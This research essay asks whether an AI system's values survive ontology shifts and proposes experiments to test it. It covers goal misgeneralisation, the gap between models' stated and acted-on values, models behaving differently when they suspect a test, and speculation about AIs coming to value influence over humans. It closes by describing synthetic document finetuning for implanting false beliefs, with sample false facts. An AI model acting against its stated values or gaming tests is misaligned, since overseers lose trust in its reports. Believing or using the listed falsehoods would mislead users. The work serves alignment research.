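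Loss of religious faith, the human example in LessWrong's entry on *ontological crisis*, is a harder case. The student who learns quantum mechanics still has friends to care about, but the former believer no longer believes there is a God to serve. Similarly, someone whose values rest on ancestor worship might conclude that the ancestors no longer exist in any form. The change in ontology does not determine whether this person drops those values, keeps them all without the old justification, reinterprets "making the ancestors happy" as something more abstract, or keeps most of them and corrects the ones that the worship had distorted.

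The evidence from humans therefore supports the robustness view fairly well for reductions but much less well for eliminations. One defence of the view is that people's deepest values are about things like feeling loved, safe or competent, and that these values survive even a loss of faith. That may be true of humans, but nobody has shown what would play the same role in a language model.

Hindsight also makes the human record of preserving values look better than it is. Contraception let people enjoy sex without having children, and many now think this preserved what they had really valued. People surveyed beforehand would probably have given mixed answers about what they valued. If people decide afterwards which of their values were the true ones, they will nearly always find that those values survived. Experimenters can avoid this bias by specifying what a value is meant to refer to before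 they induce the shift.

Unlike the previous two arguments, this one is directly about action, since the students go on living much as they did before. It applies to AI only if whatever keeps human attachments stable also exists in trained models, which it may not if that stability comes mostly from bodily needs and other people. The students also did not become much more intelligent during the course. If an AI's goals changed after a large gain in ability, the gain itself might be the cause, so an experiment should change the model's ontology while keeping its general ability as constant as possible.

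### A crisis may be an ordinary problem of generalisation

When Armstrong published his table of ontological crises in 2011, one commenter objected to the kind of AI it assumed. The table seemed to presuppose that designers would write the AI's starting beliefs and utility function in the same vocabulary, which the commenter thought unlikely. The commenter also argued that such an AI would not abandon its ontology the way de Blanc's agent does. It would become increasingly confused or use the old vocabulary to model its surprising observations. In either case, its utility function would still apply, though perhaps no longer to what the designers had in mind.

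For more realistic systems, the commenter thought the important question was how values generalise to new cases, which comes up long before any crisis. If an AI's values had generalised well up to a crisis, the commenter thought they were overwhelmingly likely to keep doing so.

Armstrong seems to have moved some way towards this position. In the title of a 2016 stub, which LessWrong lists under *ontological crisis*, he asks whether such a crisis is the same as "out of environment behaviour". The question fits the continuum in his work on concept extrapolation.

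The first half of the objection is convincing for language models, because nobody writes their utility functions. The second half makes the large assumption that training generalises well in ordinary cases. It does not always do so, since the CoinRun agents failed when experimenters merely moved a coin. Carlsmith finds language models more encouraging. In November 2025 he wrote that their good behaviour had carried over fairly well from training to real use, and that anyone who counts the bad incidents as evidence should count the good cases too.

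Even if the condition holds, an ontology shift may be an unusual new case. A new type of sandwich differs from old ones in familiar ways, such as its shape and ingredients, but an ontology shift can change the features that the agent uses to make comparisons. Experimenters could test this by choosing models that do equally well on unfamiliar cases described in the old categories, then changing the categories. If the models' earlier success poorly predicted their behavior after the change, the objection would be wrong. The test would have to measure choices, because the objection is about how values guide action, not just whether a model understands them.

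### Safe motives may not need to be very human-like

Carlsmith's argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* differs in allowing that an AI's values may be somewhat wrong. He calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. He asks what happens if the AI's concepts are slightly wrong.

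He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may also keep the second from doing so, provided the two concepts agree in the situations that matter. Two honest people might also disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases, and we could still reasonably trust both.

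The argument relies on a distinction between rejecting actions and optimising outcomes. An AI can use honesty as a filter by discarding plans that involve lying, then choosing among the rest on other grounds. Carlsmith compares this to classifying pictures of cats, which seems to need a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like picture possible. He accepts that a slightly wrong value could ruin the future if a powerful AI optimised the world for it. But he has seen no comparable argument that a slightly wrong filter would probably lead to catastrophe.

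Carlsmith also describes how the filter could fail. An AI that refuses to lie but badly wants some outcome may find a way to gain power without lying. He lists a change of ontology as another way the filter could fail. If an AI learned its concept of lying in something like Newtonian terms and then began to think in something like quantum terms, the concept might no longer apply to the world in the same way. The AI's other goals would then push it toward exactly the cases where the filter had shifted. He thinks a broader motive, such as following instructions, might fail more safely. If an AI pursues outcomes only because someone has told it to, weakening that motive might also weaken the pursuit, leaving the AI less useful but not more dangerous.

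This argument is about what an AI does, and Carlsmith says explicitly that he is not asking whether it knows which actions its instructions allow. The argument would be wrong if small changes in a concept like honesty tended to open up dangerous options in particular. An experiment could test this by shifting a model's ontology and comparing how well it screens plans for dishonesty with how well it searches for the most honest plan. Carlsmith would expect the shift to do more damage in the second task. He still calls relying on powerful AIs with alien motives extremely scary. He suggests that developers should, where possible, increase an AI's capabilities only where it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it before giving it more dangerous options. Before giving it those options, developers could also check whether any change in its ontology had altered what it protects.

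## What each view predicts when the world model is changed

Suppose developers train an agent to prevent animal pain on a farm. It reads sensor data and a vet's notes, then decides which animals to treat. In every training case, an injured animal's nerves send a damage signal to its brain, and the animal also feels distress. The agent then learns from new textbooks that the signal and the distress can each occur without the other, and that "pain" is a loose old word for both. Before the agent read the textbooks, the developers wrote down that by "pain" they meant distress.

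The agent now has two calves and one dose of a painkiller that would work on either. One calf has a fresh wound that sends strong damage signals, but the calf feels nothing because of an earlier drug. The other calf's wound healed weeks ago and sends no signal, yet the calf is still in great distress. The designers would want the agent to treat the distressed calf.

### Six possible outcomes

| What the agent does | On the robustness view | On the fragility view |
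|---|---|---|
| Treats the distressed calf | Most likely | Possible, partly by luck |
| Treats the calf with the damage signal | Unlikely | Likely |
| Treats whichever calf the notes describe as in "pain" | Unlikely | Fairly likely |
| Chooses differently in different training runs | Unlikely | Likely |
| Stops treating animals | Very unlikely | Possible but rare |
| Asks which one the designers meant | Fairly likely | Fairly likely |

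A single agent that treats the distressed calf proves little, because if its value could as easily have attached to either half of the split, it had an even chance of attaching to the right one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a precise condition for this kind of tie, calling a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. An agent trained there may keep its abilities in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. The result doesn't establish how often this happens, which is what the two views disagree about. An experimenter could train twenty agents that differ only in their random starting point. If ten treated each calf, half would look like successes even though nothing in the training had fixed what the value was about.

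Some supporters of the fragility view would think the agent more likely to favour damage signals than felt distress. Damage signals are ordinary facts about nerves, whereas felt distress is closer to the reflective concepts for which Yudkowsky expects the poorest match between humans and AIs. A supporter of the robustness view could reply that people who write about why pain is bad mostly describe how it feels, so pretraining should lead the agent to favour distress.

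Like an agent that reacts only to "surgery", an agent that follows the word "pain" may never have connected its value to its world model. The experimenter can detect this by changing which calf's notes contain the word "pain", both before and after the agent reads the textbooks.

An agent like de Blanc's would stop acting, but a language model's dispositions keep operating, so both sides should consider this outcome unlikely in a language model. If it did happen, the first thing to check would be whether the agent had also stopped feeding the animals, which would suggest that the new training had caused general damage.

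The result is hardest to interpret when the agent asks what to do. The right action can be unclear after an extreme ontology change, as Armstrong told AXRP, so asking may be the best response. But developers also train assistants to ask about ambiguous requests, so an agent that cared only about damage signals might ask out of habit. The experimenter can learn more by making the vet unreachable until morning and seeing which calf the agent treats in the meantime.

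### A similar split in an experiment on trading ships

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest existing experiment, though it had a different purpose. It tested whether midtraining, which is further pretraining before the final behavioural training, can determine a model's motive when the later training fits more than one. The models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Some were midtrained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives favoured the same ship.

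When the motives conflicted, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the models that had read about profit chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time. When Baines and colleagues repeated the final training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive, the rates fell to 13% and 46%.

These models did not undergo an ontology shift, because price and compliance with the charter were separate from the start. But their training, like the farm agent's, fit two motives equally well, and the result partly supports each side. Text from earlier training determined which motive the models learned. Supporters of the robustness view hope pretraining will do roughly the same for distress. However, 164 examples were enough to undo most of the effect of 190 million tokens.

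A few stray training cases could therefore decide the outcome of the farm experiment. If the training data included cases of anaesthetised animals, with a damage signal but no distress, the agent's choice between the calves might reflect those cases and reveal little about the ontology shift. The experimenter should search the data for such cases and either remove or count them.

The agent's statements about distress would also be a poor guide. In ordinary chat, the charter models knew and endorsed the charter at about the same rate after the 2% change as before it. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the final stage. A model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word, then picked the profitable ship anyway.

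Without the conflicting examples, the charter models followed the charter at a steady rate however much more the charter's ship cost, but with them, the rate dropped sharply as the price difference grew. A farm agent might likewise treat the distressed calf when both treatments cost the same, but not when relieving distress costs twice as much, so a test at a single price difference could mislead.

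### Explaining distress or denying that it exists

In a reduction, which is a different kind of ontology shift from a split, the farm agent would learn that distress is a certain pattern of activity in the brain. Supporters of the robustness view expect it to keep treating animals that show the pattern. Most supporters of the fragility view would probably expect this too, at least while the agent can choose only ordinary treatments. They would worry more if the agent had a thousand options and one of them suppressed whatever the brain scanner measures without making the animal feel better.

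Abram Demski's follow-up to Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* discusses a messier case, depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI that understood all of these problems might have no single concept of depression. Demski warns that it might adopt the goal of convincing people that their depression is cured, or fall back on the flawed human model and give them poor treatment. Where no good translation exists, he would like the AI to fail gracefully rather than just use the best translation it can find.

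In an elimination, the textbooks would say that animals feel nothing. Ancestor worshippers who lose their belief face a similar change. In Demski's version, they have explained even honesty and not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep those values without the explanation, drop them all, or keep only what they would have valued anyway.

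The farm agent has counterparts to all three. It might continue as before, stop treating animals, or treat only injuries that threaten their health. The robustness view fits continuing as before, and perhaps the selective response. The fragility view fits a total loss of concern, or selective treatment that the designers find bizarre. But if animals really felt nothing, the designers might want the agent to stop giving painkillers. Demski argues that people in this position might not trust their first reaction and would need philosophical help. An elimination therefore tests the two views only if the designers decide beforehand what the agent should do when the thing they meant turns out not to exist.

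### Values reformulated in the new concepts

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how values can change, rather than simply survive or disappear, when people restate them in a better ontology. An egoist who comes to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree no longer has a single future self to care about. A reasonable egoist would then start to care about people who are "partially them", and so move closer to a utilitarian. In Ngo's other example, the new ontology moves people's values apart. Two people who both refuse to coerce others come to see their own minds as made of many parts. One decides that the moral part may bully the rest, and the other decides that this is coercion too.

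*Value systematization* describes how a similar process might work in AIs. Ngo defines this as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Pressure towards simplicity pushes the agent to adopt a few broad values, while what he calls conservatism pushes it to keep the values it already has. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty is only a means to welfare, and begin to lie when lying is useful. An AI that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value "benevolence towards other agents", while one that valued emotional connections and appearing trustworthy might come to value "gaining influence over humans". Ngo agrees that all of this is very speculative.

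The farm agent might come to value something like keeping animals out of states they try to escape, with distress as the main example and damage signals as a minor one. Ngo thinks values have an advantage if they are simple to represent in the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. To test this, an experimenter could write two sets of textbooks that agree on every fact about the calves, but use different concepts to explain most animal behaviour. One set would use distress, and the other would use damage signals. If the robustness view is right, agents should treat the distressed calf after reading either set. Ngo's account suggests the choice would follow whichever concept explained more of the behaviour in the textbooks. The fragility view also allows the choice to change, but gives less reason to expect it to change in that direction.

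He also describes the opposite process, value concretisation, in which a value becomes narrower. An AI that valued acquiring resources might come to value only money, if money was the only resource in its later training. An agent trained only on wounded animals could come to value healing wounds before it had read any textbook. To rule this out, the experimenter would need a comparison agent that had the same training but kept the old categories.

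In the comments, one critic asked why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth that summarises them, when it could use the summary for quick decisions and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are often too poorly defined to check against, because they don't specify what to do when they conflict or what counts as lying. The farm agent has this problem, since nothing in its training determined which half of pain mattered. Ngo's argument is weaker for an agent whose value was already well defined.

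### When a result favours one view

How far a result should move an undecided reader depends on how probable each view made it:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | robustness view) / P(result | fragility view)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. All the probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose the farm agent asks which kind of pain the designers meant. If this result has a probability of 0.7 under the robustness view and 0.6 under the fragility view, it moves even odds only to about 1.2 to 1 in favor of robustness. Now suppose that most of the twenty agents treated the distressed calf even though the damage signal was the easier feature to learn. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, this result moves even odds to 7 to 1. It would take about thirteen independent results of the weaker sort to match this, and results from agents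 that share a base model and a set of textbooks are unlikely to be independent.

Some experiments are informative only if the agent fails. Suppose the robustness view gives a 0.95 probability that the agent will cope with a reduction, and the fragility view gives 0.8. A success would shift the odds towards the robustness view by a factor of only about 1.2. A failure, which has a probability of 0.05 on the robustness view and 0.2 on the fragility view, would shift them towards the fragility view by a factor of 4.

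Doubt about whether the ontology shift happened also weakens the evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the textbooks didn't change the agents' world model, and that without a change there is a 0.5 probability that most of them would treat the distressed calf, whichever view is right. The two probabilities then become 0.6 and 0.3, so the same result moves the odds only to 2 to 1. A manipulation check, which tests whether the world model changed as planned, can restore most of the evidence's lost strength.

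A result that distinguishes the two main views may not distinguish either of them from Ngo's. In this example, if agents treat the distressed calf, their choice is strong evidence against the fragility view. But if distress was also the simpler concept in the textbooks, Ngo would have expected the same choice. Only the version with the explanations reversed could then distinguish his view from the robustness view.

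### Explaining away an unwelcome result

If the agents treat the wounded calf, supporters of the robustness view can say that the new textbooks may have damaged the agents' general reasoning, or that the agents may not have understood which calf was in distress. To address this objection, the experimenter should decide in advance how well an agent must do on ordinary farm tasks, and on factual questions about the two calves, for its choice to count. Supporters can also say that the agents never had the intended value. Answering this objection requires testing the agents before the shift, on unfamiliar cases described in the old categories.

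Thane Ruthenis offers a more extreme defence in the comments on Ngo's *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*. Ngo worries that many human values are messy rules of thumb, which people will find hard to keep caring about once they understand them deeply. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may learn to see every action under uncertainty as a kind of bet. Ruthenis replied that real values are fully robust to ontology shifts, and suggested that this robustness might even define a value. Another commenter imagined a robot that cares only about pleasant experiences and learns that its universe contains none. Ruthenis agreed that the universe would be worthless to this robot but said its values would not have changed.

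If a value is defined as whatever survives the shift, no experiment can count against the robustness view. A third commenter described a believer who loses their faith as one agent dying and another taking its place, which would mean that neither agent changed its values. An experimenter can avoid both problems by identifying the value from the agent's choices before the shift and by treating the model that reads the textbooks as the same agent throughout.

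If the agents treat the distressed calf, supporters of the fragility view can say that the shift was too small, and that the agents may have learned new vocabulary but kept choosing in the old terms. *Science-informed normativity* mentions this possibility, in which an agent simply pretends to have the old ontology, as an unreasonable way of carrying values into a new one. The manipulation check should therefore cover how the agent predicts and plans as well as how it answers questions, and the experimenter should set the passing score before seeing any choices. Supporters can also say that the agent was too weak, or had too few options, for its error to show, but they would have to name in advance a level of ability and a number of options at which they expect damage.

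Someone defending Ngo's view would also have to say, before the agents read the textbooks, which concept in each set is simpler and by what measure. Otherwise, they could easily claim afterward that whatever the agents valued was simpler.

Some of these replies may be correct. Present models may be too weak to show the failures that worry Yudkowsky, and a poorly made set of textbooks can leave a model confused. But a supporter who believes this before the experiment should assign each possible result nearly the same probability under both views, and so should not count a favorable result as evidence either.

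## How to tell whether a goal still refers to what was intended

To test these predictions, experimenters need to measure what an agent's goal refers to. This is hard because two agents can behave identically throughout training even if their goals refer to different things.

### Caring about a description or about a kind

The classic philosophical example is Twin Earth, a planet Putnam (1975) imagines in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about "water". Putnam argues that they still meant different things. Someone who points at a glass and calls it water means whatever is the same liquid as that, and finding out what qualifies may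 take a great deal of science. The man on Earth was therefore already talking about H₂O, though he would have mistaken XYZ for it.

Goals can differ in the same way. Suppose an agent looks after the water tanks at a chemical plant. It might care about whatever fits a description, such as "clear, drinkable liquid", or about the kind of substance it met in training. As long as every tank holds ordinary water, nobody can tell which. Then the agent learns that some tanks hold XYZ. Two tanks spring a leak, one holding H₂O that rust has turned brown and the other holding clear XYZ, and the agent has time to save only one. It will save the XYZ if it cares about the description, and the H₂O if it cares about the kind.

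The right choice depends on what the designers wanted the water for. If the plant needs H₂O for a reaction, they meant the kind. If the tanks supply a town with drinking water, XYZ would work as well, and they probably meant something closer to the description. If the robustness view is correct, the agent will protect whichever they meant.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue against skeptics that the history connecting text to real things may be enough for a language model's words to refer to them, even though the model has only ever encountered text. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) extends Putnam's Twin Earth example to two physically identical thinkers who know the world only through language. The thinker on Earth would use "water" to refer to H₂O, and the one on Twin Earth would use it to refer to XYZ.

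If this is correct, the words an agent uses are a poor guide to its goal. The tank agent's word "water" might refer to H₂O because the people who wrote its training text used the word that way, even if the agent would save the clear liquid every time. An experimenter should therefore measure which liquid the agent saves.

### Scoring an agent on conflict cases

The two leaking tanks are a conflict case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests game-playing agents in a similar way, on what it calls distinguishing levels.

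A single conflict case rarely rules out every wrong goal. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes an AI that learns to put a strawberry on a pedestal from a person who presses a button whenever they see one there. The training data fit the concepts "strawberry", "object from a strawberry farm", "thing that makes this person think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". A plastic strawberry separates the first two concepts from the last two, but it would take a wild strawberry to separate the first from the second. Experimenters should score each choice against the facts they wrote into the case, because a judge who saw only a photograph of the pedestal would accept the plastic strawberry.

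The referent score is the share of conflict cases in which the agent protects the intended referent, counting only cases where it passed a comprehension check:

referent score = (cases where it passed the check and protected the referent) / (cases where it passed the check)

The check is needed because an agent can fail by mistake to protect something it cares about. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, though by "elm" he means elms. If he had to water the elms in a park, his mistakes wouldn't show which trees he wanted to help. To run the check on the tank agent, experimenters might ask which tank holds H₂O and what will happen to each tank if nobody acts. They should put these questions to a second copy of the agent that has read the same case, so that the questions don't give the first copy a hint.

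Further training of any kind can weaken earlier behaviour, so the experimenter also needs a control model. It trains on an equal amount of text in the same style and on the same subjects, but without the shift. Here is an invented example:

| | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted model | 92% | 70% | −22 points |
| Control model | 91% | 88% | −3 points |

The effect of the shift is −22 − (−3) = −19 points. If each percentage came from 200 cases, the 95% margin of error would be about ±9.5 points, so the drop would be hard to attribute to chance. But this margin covers only one pair of models, and another training run might give a different result.

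With two tanks, an agent that guesses will score 50%. A score of 70% could come from an agent that deliberately protects the correct tank in 40% of cases and guesses in the rest. A third tank, whose contents are worthless on either reading of the goal, would help expose the guessing.

The comprehension check can introduce a bias of its own. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave models everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. The models had to pick the action that best fitted a named value and, in a separate condition, choose as a person who held that value would. Accuracy was up to 6.6% lower in the second condition, and up to 10% lower when Huang and colleagues counted only the dilemmas where the model had recognised the right action. They took this to show that models can recognise a value without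 acting on it. Some of the increase in the gap is probably due to chance, though, because a model will usually do a little worse on a second test if researchers keep only the cases it got right on the first.

Subtracting the control's change should remove most of this bias if both models pass the check about equally often. If the shifted model passed on 60% of cases and the control on 95%, their scores would come from different sets of cases. The experimenter should then compare the two models only on cases that both passed.

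### Asking, forcing a choice and charging a price

Just asking an agent what it wants to protect would take much less work. Economists call the answer a stated preference, and the preference that someone's choices imply a revealed preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they give in answer to general questions with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios.

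The values a model states can differ sharply from those it acts on. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of values, such as privacy and care, and used the answers to rank 16 values. They then ranked the same values by the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when deciding.

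People show a similar gap between the values they state and the choices they make. Huang and colleagues compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in their dilemmas, and found an average correlation of 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 people.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison to Chiu and colleagues on 24 models, but let the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when stating what they valued. This removed the weakest preferences from the stated ranking, and for one large Llama model the correlation between that ranking and its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few clear choices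 remained. A referent score should therefore come from forced choices, with a second run that lets the agent abstain. If the tank agent abstains in most cases, its forced choices probably express only a weak preference.

In *Alignment Revisited*, models had to decide what to do about a runaway trolley that they had little reason to think was real. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that even a forced choice has no consequences for the model if the story is made up. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they chose. The models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, a preference one would not expect a model to volunteer. Several also favoured an option because of its position in the list, so Wang and colleagues randomised the order and corrected for the bias.

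In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms containing letters, and sometimes charged them for entry. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite subjects, and those in the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. When entry was free, Claude Opus 4 went first to its favourite subjects in nine sessions out of ten, and 42% of the letters it read came from that room. In another condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room full of criticism cost 2. Across the whole experiment, Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between what the models said and what they did, though the correlations were more reliable for some models and conditions than others. This is more encouraging than the result from Chiu and colleagues, perhaps because a favourite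 subject is easier to report than a trade-off between values.

For the tank agent, the sacrifice might be using up most of the day's repair budget to save the H₂O. The most the agent will give up measures how much the referent matters to it. The test should also let the agent act with real tools over many steps. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents, and models that score well on judgement can act destructively when their goals conflict.

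A poor choice may also result from a mistaken belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate beliefs from preferences in medical diagnosis. They asked four models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose the patient or defer the decision. They used the answers to calculate the penalty each model must be assigning to a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. The penalties the models reported for the task matched only 24–58% of their decisions. The calculated penalties matched 61–82%, but had the advantage of being fitted to those same decisions.

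In a further test, Yamin and colleagues told the models the true probability of disease. This should have changed only the models' beliefs, but predictions that assumed so had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions also allowed for a change in how the models weighed their errors, and the models had become less willing to defer. If one number in a prompt can change how a model weighs its errors, a whole new ontology may well do the same. The control model's text should therefore contain about as many new facts as the shifted model's, so that subtracting the control's change removes such side effects.

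### Deciding what the designers meant

A conflict case needs a right answer. In an artificial world, the experimenter can supply one by inventing two liquids, training the agent on samples of one, and recording in advance that the goal refers to that liquid. The agent must also have some way to learn which liquid is meant. If its training fits both "this liquid" and "any clear liquid", a record the agent never sees can't make one reading correct for it.

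The note should also cover what happens if the intended thing turns out not to exist. Putnam points out that someone who points at a glass of gin, mistaking it for water, doesn't want "water" to mean gin, and that some fallback condition then applies.

Results about invented liquids may not carry over to values like honesty. For values, experimenters could ask a panel of people what the intended referent is in each case, but the panel is likely to split on the cases that best separate a description from a kind. People disagree even about water. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe described Twin Earth to members of the public. Among those who heard about the liquid that looks just like water and passed a comprehension check, 21% said that it was water, 25% said that it wasn't, and 54% said that it was water in one sense but not in another. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019)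 also found that ordinary speakers consider both appearance and underlying nature when they classify things.

Stating the purpose might help. Tobia and colleagues expected people to apply the chemical sense when a chemist requests a sample of water, and the everyday sense when a mother tells her child not to play in it. Panel members should also be able to say they are undecided. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) show that forced comparisons can distort the answers of people with conflicting priorities, and suggest that allowing indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. Individual answers will still be noisy. When Huang and colleagues repeated a few dilemmas with the options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

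It also matters whether the panel answers before or after reading the new textbooks. People who haven't read them may not understand the choice, while those who have read them have been through the ontology shift themselves, and their values may have changed too. An experimenter could ask both groups and keep the cases on which they agree, but this would discard many of the cases where a shift is most likely to do damage. A good score on real values is therefore weaker evidence for the robustness view than it seems.

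### Other explanations of a low score

An agent may score badly because it is incompetent rather than because it has the wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Langosco and colleagues (2022) with separating an agent's ability to reach its targets from whether it has the right targets. The comprehension check catches some incompetence, but an agent can understand a case and still carry out its plan badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides two further checks by measuring how well agents do on ordinary levels and how well they achieve the wrong goal on levels that distinguish it from the intended one. An incompetent tank agent would lose both tanks or save one at random, whereas an agent with the wrong goal would reliably save the clear liquid.

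The agent may not have a goal at all. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that the facts may not settle which attribution is correct. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining leads to the garden. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. The equivalent test for the tank agent would be to block its usual way of saving the H₂O and see whether it finds another. If it always turns the same valve, even when the valve is broken, it probably has a habit rather than a goal that could lose its referent.

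Smith and colleagues also discuss role-play. When a prompt puts a model in a fictional scenario, researchers can't easily tell whether the model is pursuing an aim or playing a character. The tank agent might save the XYZ because it thinks Twin Earth is a story and that this is the expected ending. To check for this, the experimenter can present the same cases as routine maintenance tickets and see whether the agent's choices change. Some prompts also appear to change what a model believes, which is another reason why the copy that takes the comprehension check should read the whole case first.

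An agent that recognises a test may do what it thinks the testers want, which could raise or lower the score. Subtracting the control's change removes this effect only if both models are equally likely to suspect a test. They may not be, because a model that has just read many textbooks about XYZ has more reason to be suspicious of a question about XYZ. Hiding the conflict cases among hundreds of ordinary jobs would help. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they cut off the models' work after 300 tokens to save money. The models didn't know this would happen, so they had to choose as if they would finish the job.

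Finally, the agent may never have had the intended goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 in capable agents with correctly specified rewards. The best-known example is the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another, in which agents learned to open chests in a game with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they collected every key, though they needed only half of them.

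Language models can fail in the same way. *Institutional AI* also describes a test in which Gopher, an early language model, had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. It asked a question even when there were no unknowns. It had apparently learned to always ask at least one question, whether or not it needed the answer. The trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues is more worrying because a few stray examples were enough to change which motive a model learned.

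Values may also vary with circumstances unrelated to ontology. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) mentions evidence that Claude expresses significantly different values when people prompt it in different languages. An experimenter could run the conflict cases in several languages before the ontology shift to measure how much the score varies without it.

The score before the shift should show whether the agent ever had the intended goal, but an agent can take this test only if its old ontology can express the conflict. The tank agent meets this requirement because, before it learns about XYZ, it can understand that a chemist has found a different liquid in the second tank. If the old ontology can't describe the difference, a low score after the shift can't show whether the shift changed what the goal refers to or whether the goal had never distinguished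 the two things.

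## Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

The tests described so far assume that an experimenter can change how an agent models the world. Even changing a single belief is hard, because a model may learn to repeat a claim without using it. It might say that cakes bake at 450°F, then write smart-oven code that heats to 350°F. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that the core problem is measurement, since language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies that may conflict, rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check.

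Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe it or not*, measured several of these tendencies together, which they called belief depth. A deep belief affects tasks that never mention it, survives challenge, and is represented inside the network similarly to genuine knowledge. They used this standard to compare synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two other ways of implanting beliefs. They wanted to help safety researchers control what models take to be true, and did not study ontology shifts.

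### From a claim to 80,000 documents

SDF starts from a claim, such as the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. The experimenter expands it into a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. The description gives background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences. It also settles questions the claim leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

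A language model then generates documents from the universe context. It lists document types that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and produces specific ideas for each. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then criticises and revises them. The documents for one fact total about 20 million tokens, which cost Slocum and colleagues roughly $80.

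The researchers put a short tag at the start of each of 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Then they trained a finished chat model to predict this text, as in pretraining, but adjusted only a small set of added weights. The model read the tags but was not trained to produce them, so it could learn to associate the new material with the tag. Without the tags and web pages, models tended to bring up the claim where it didn't belong. One that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy.

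Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see which features mattered. Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with the universe context. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in tasks where it was only indirectly relevant.

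The farm agent's textbooks would therefore need to show the new categories being used in many settings, and direct questions would be a poor test of whether the agent had adopted them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, get variety by crossing eighteen document types with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, from explaining it in detail to mentioning it in passing.

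### Using a false fact in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts, in four classes that roughly track how hard each fact is to implant:

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before that date | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
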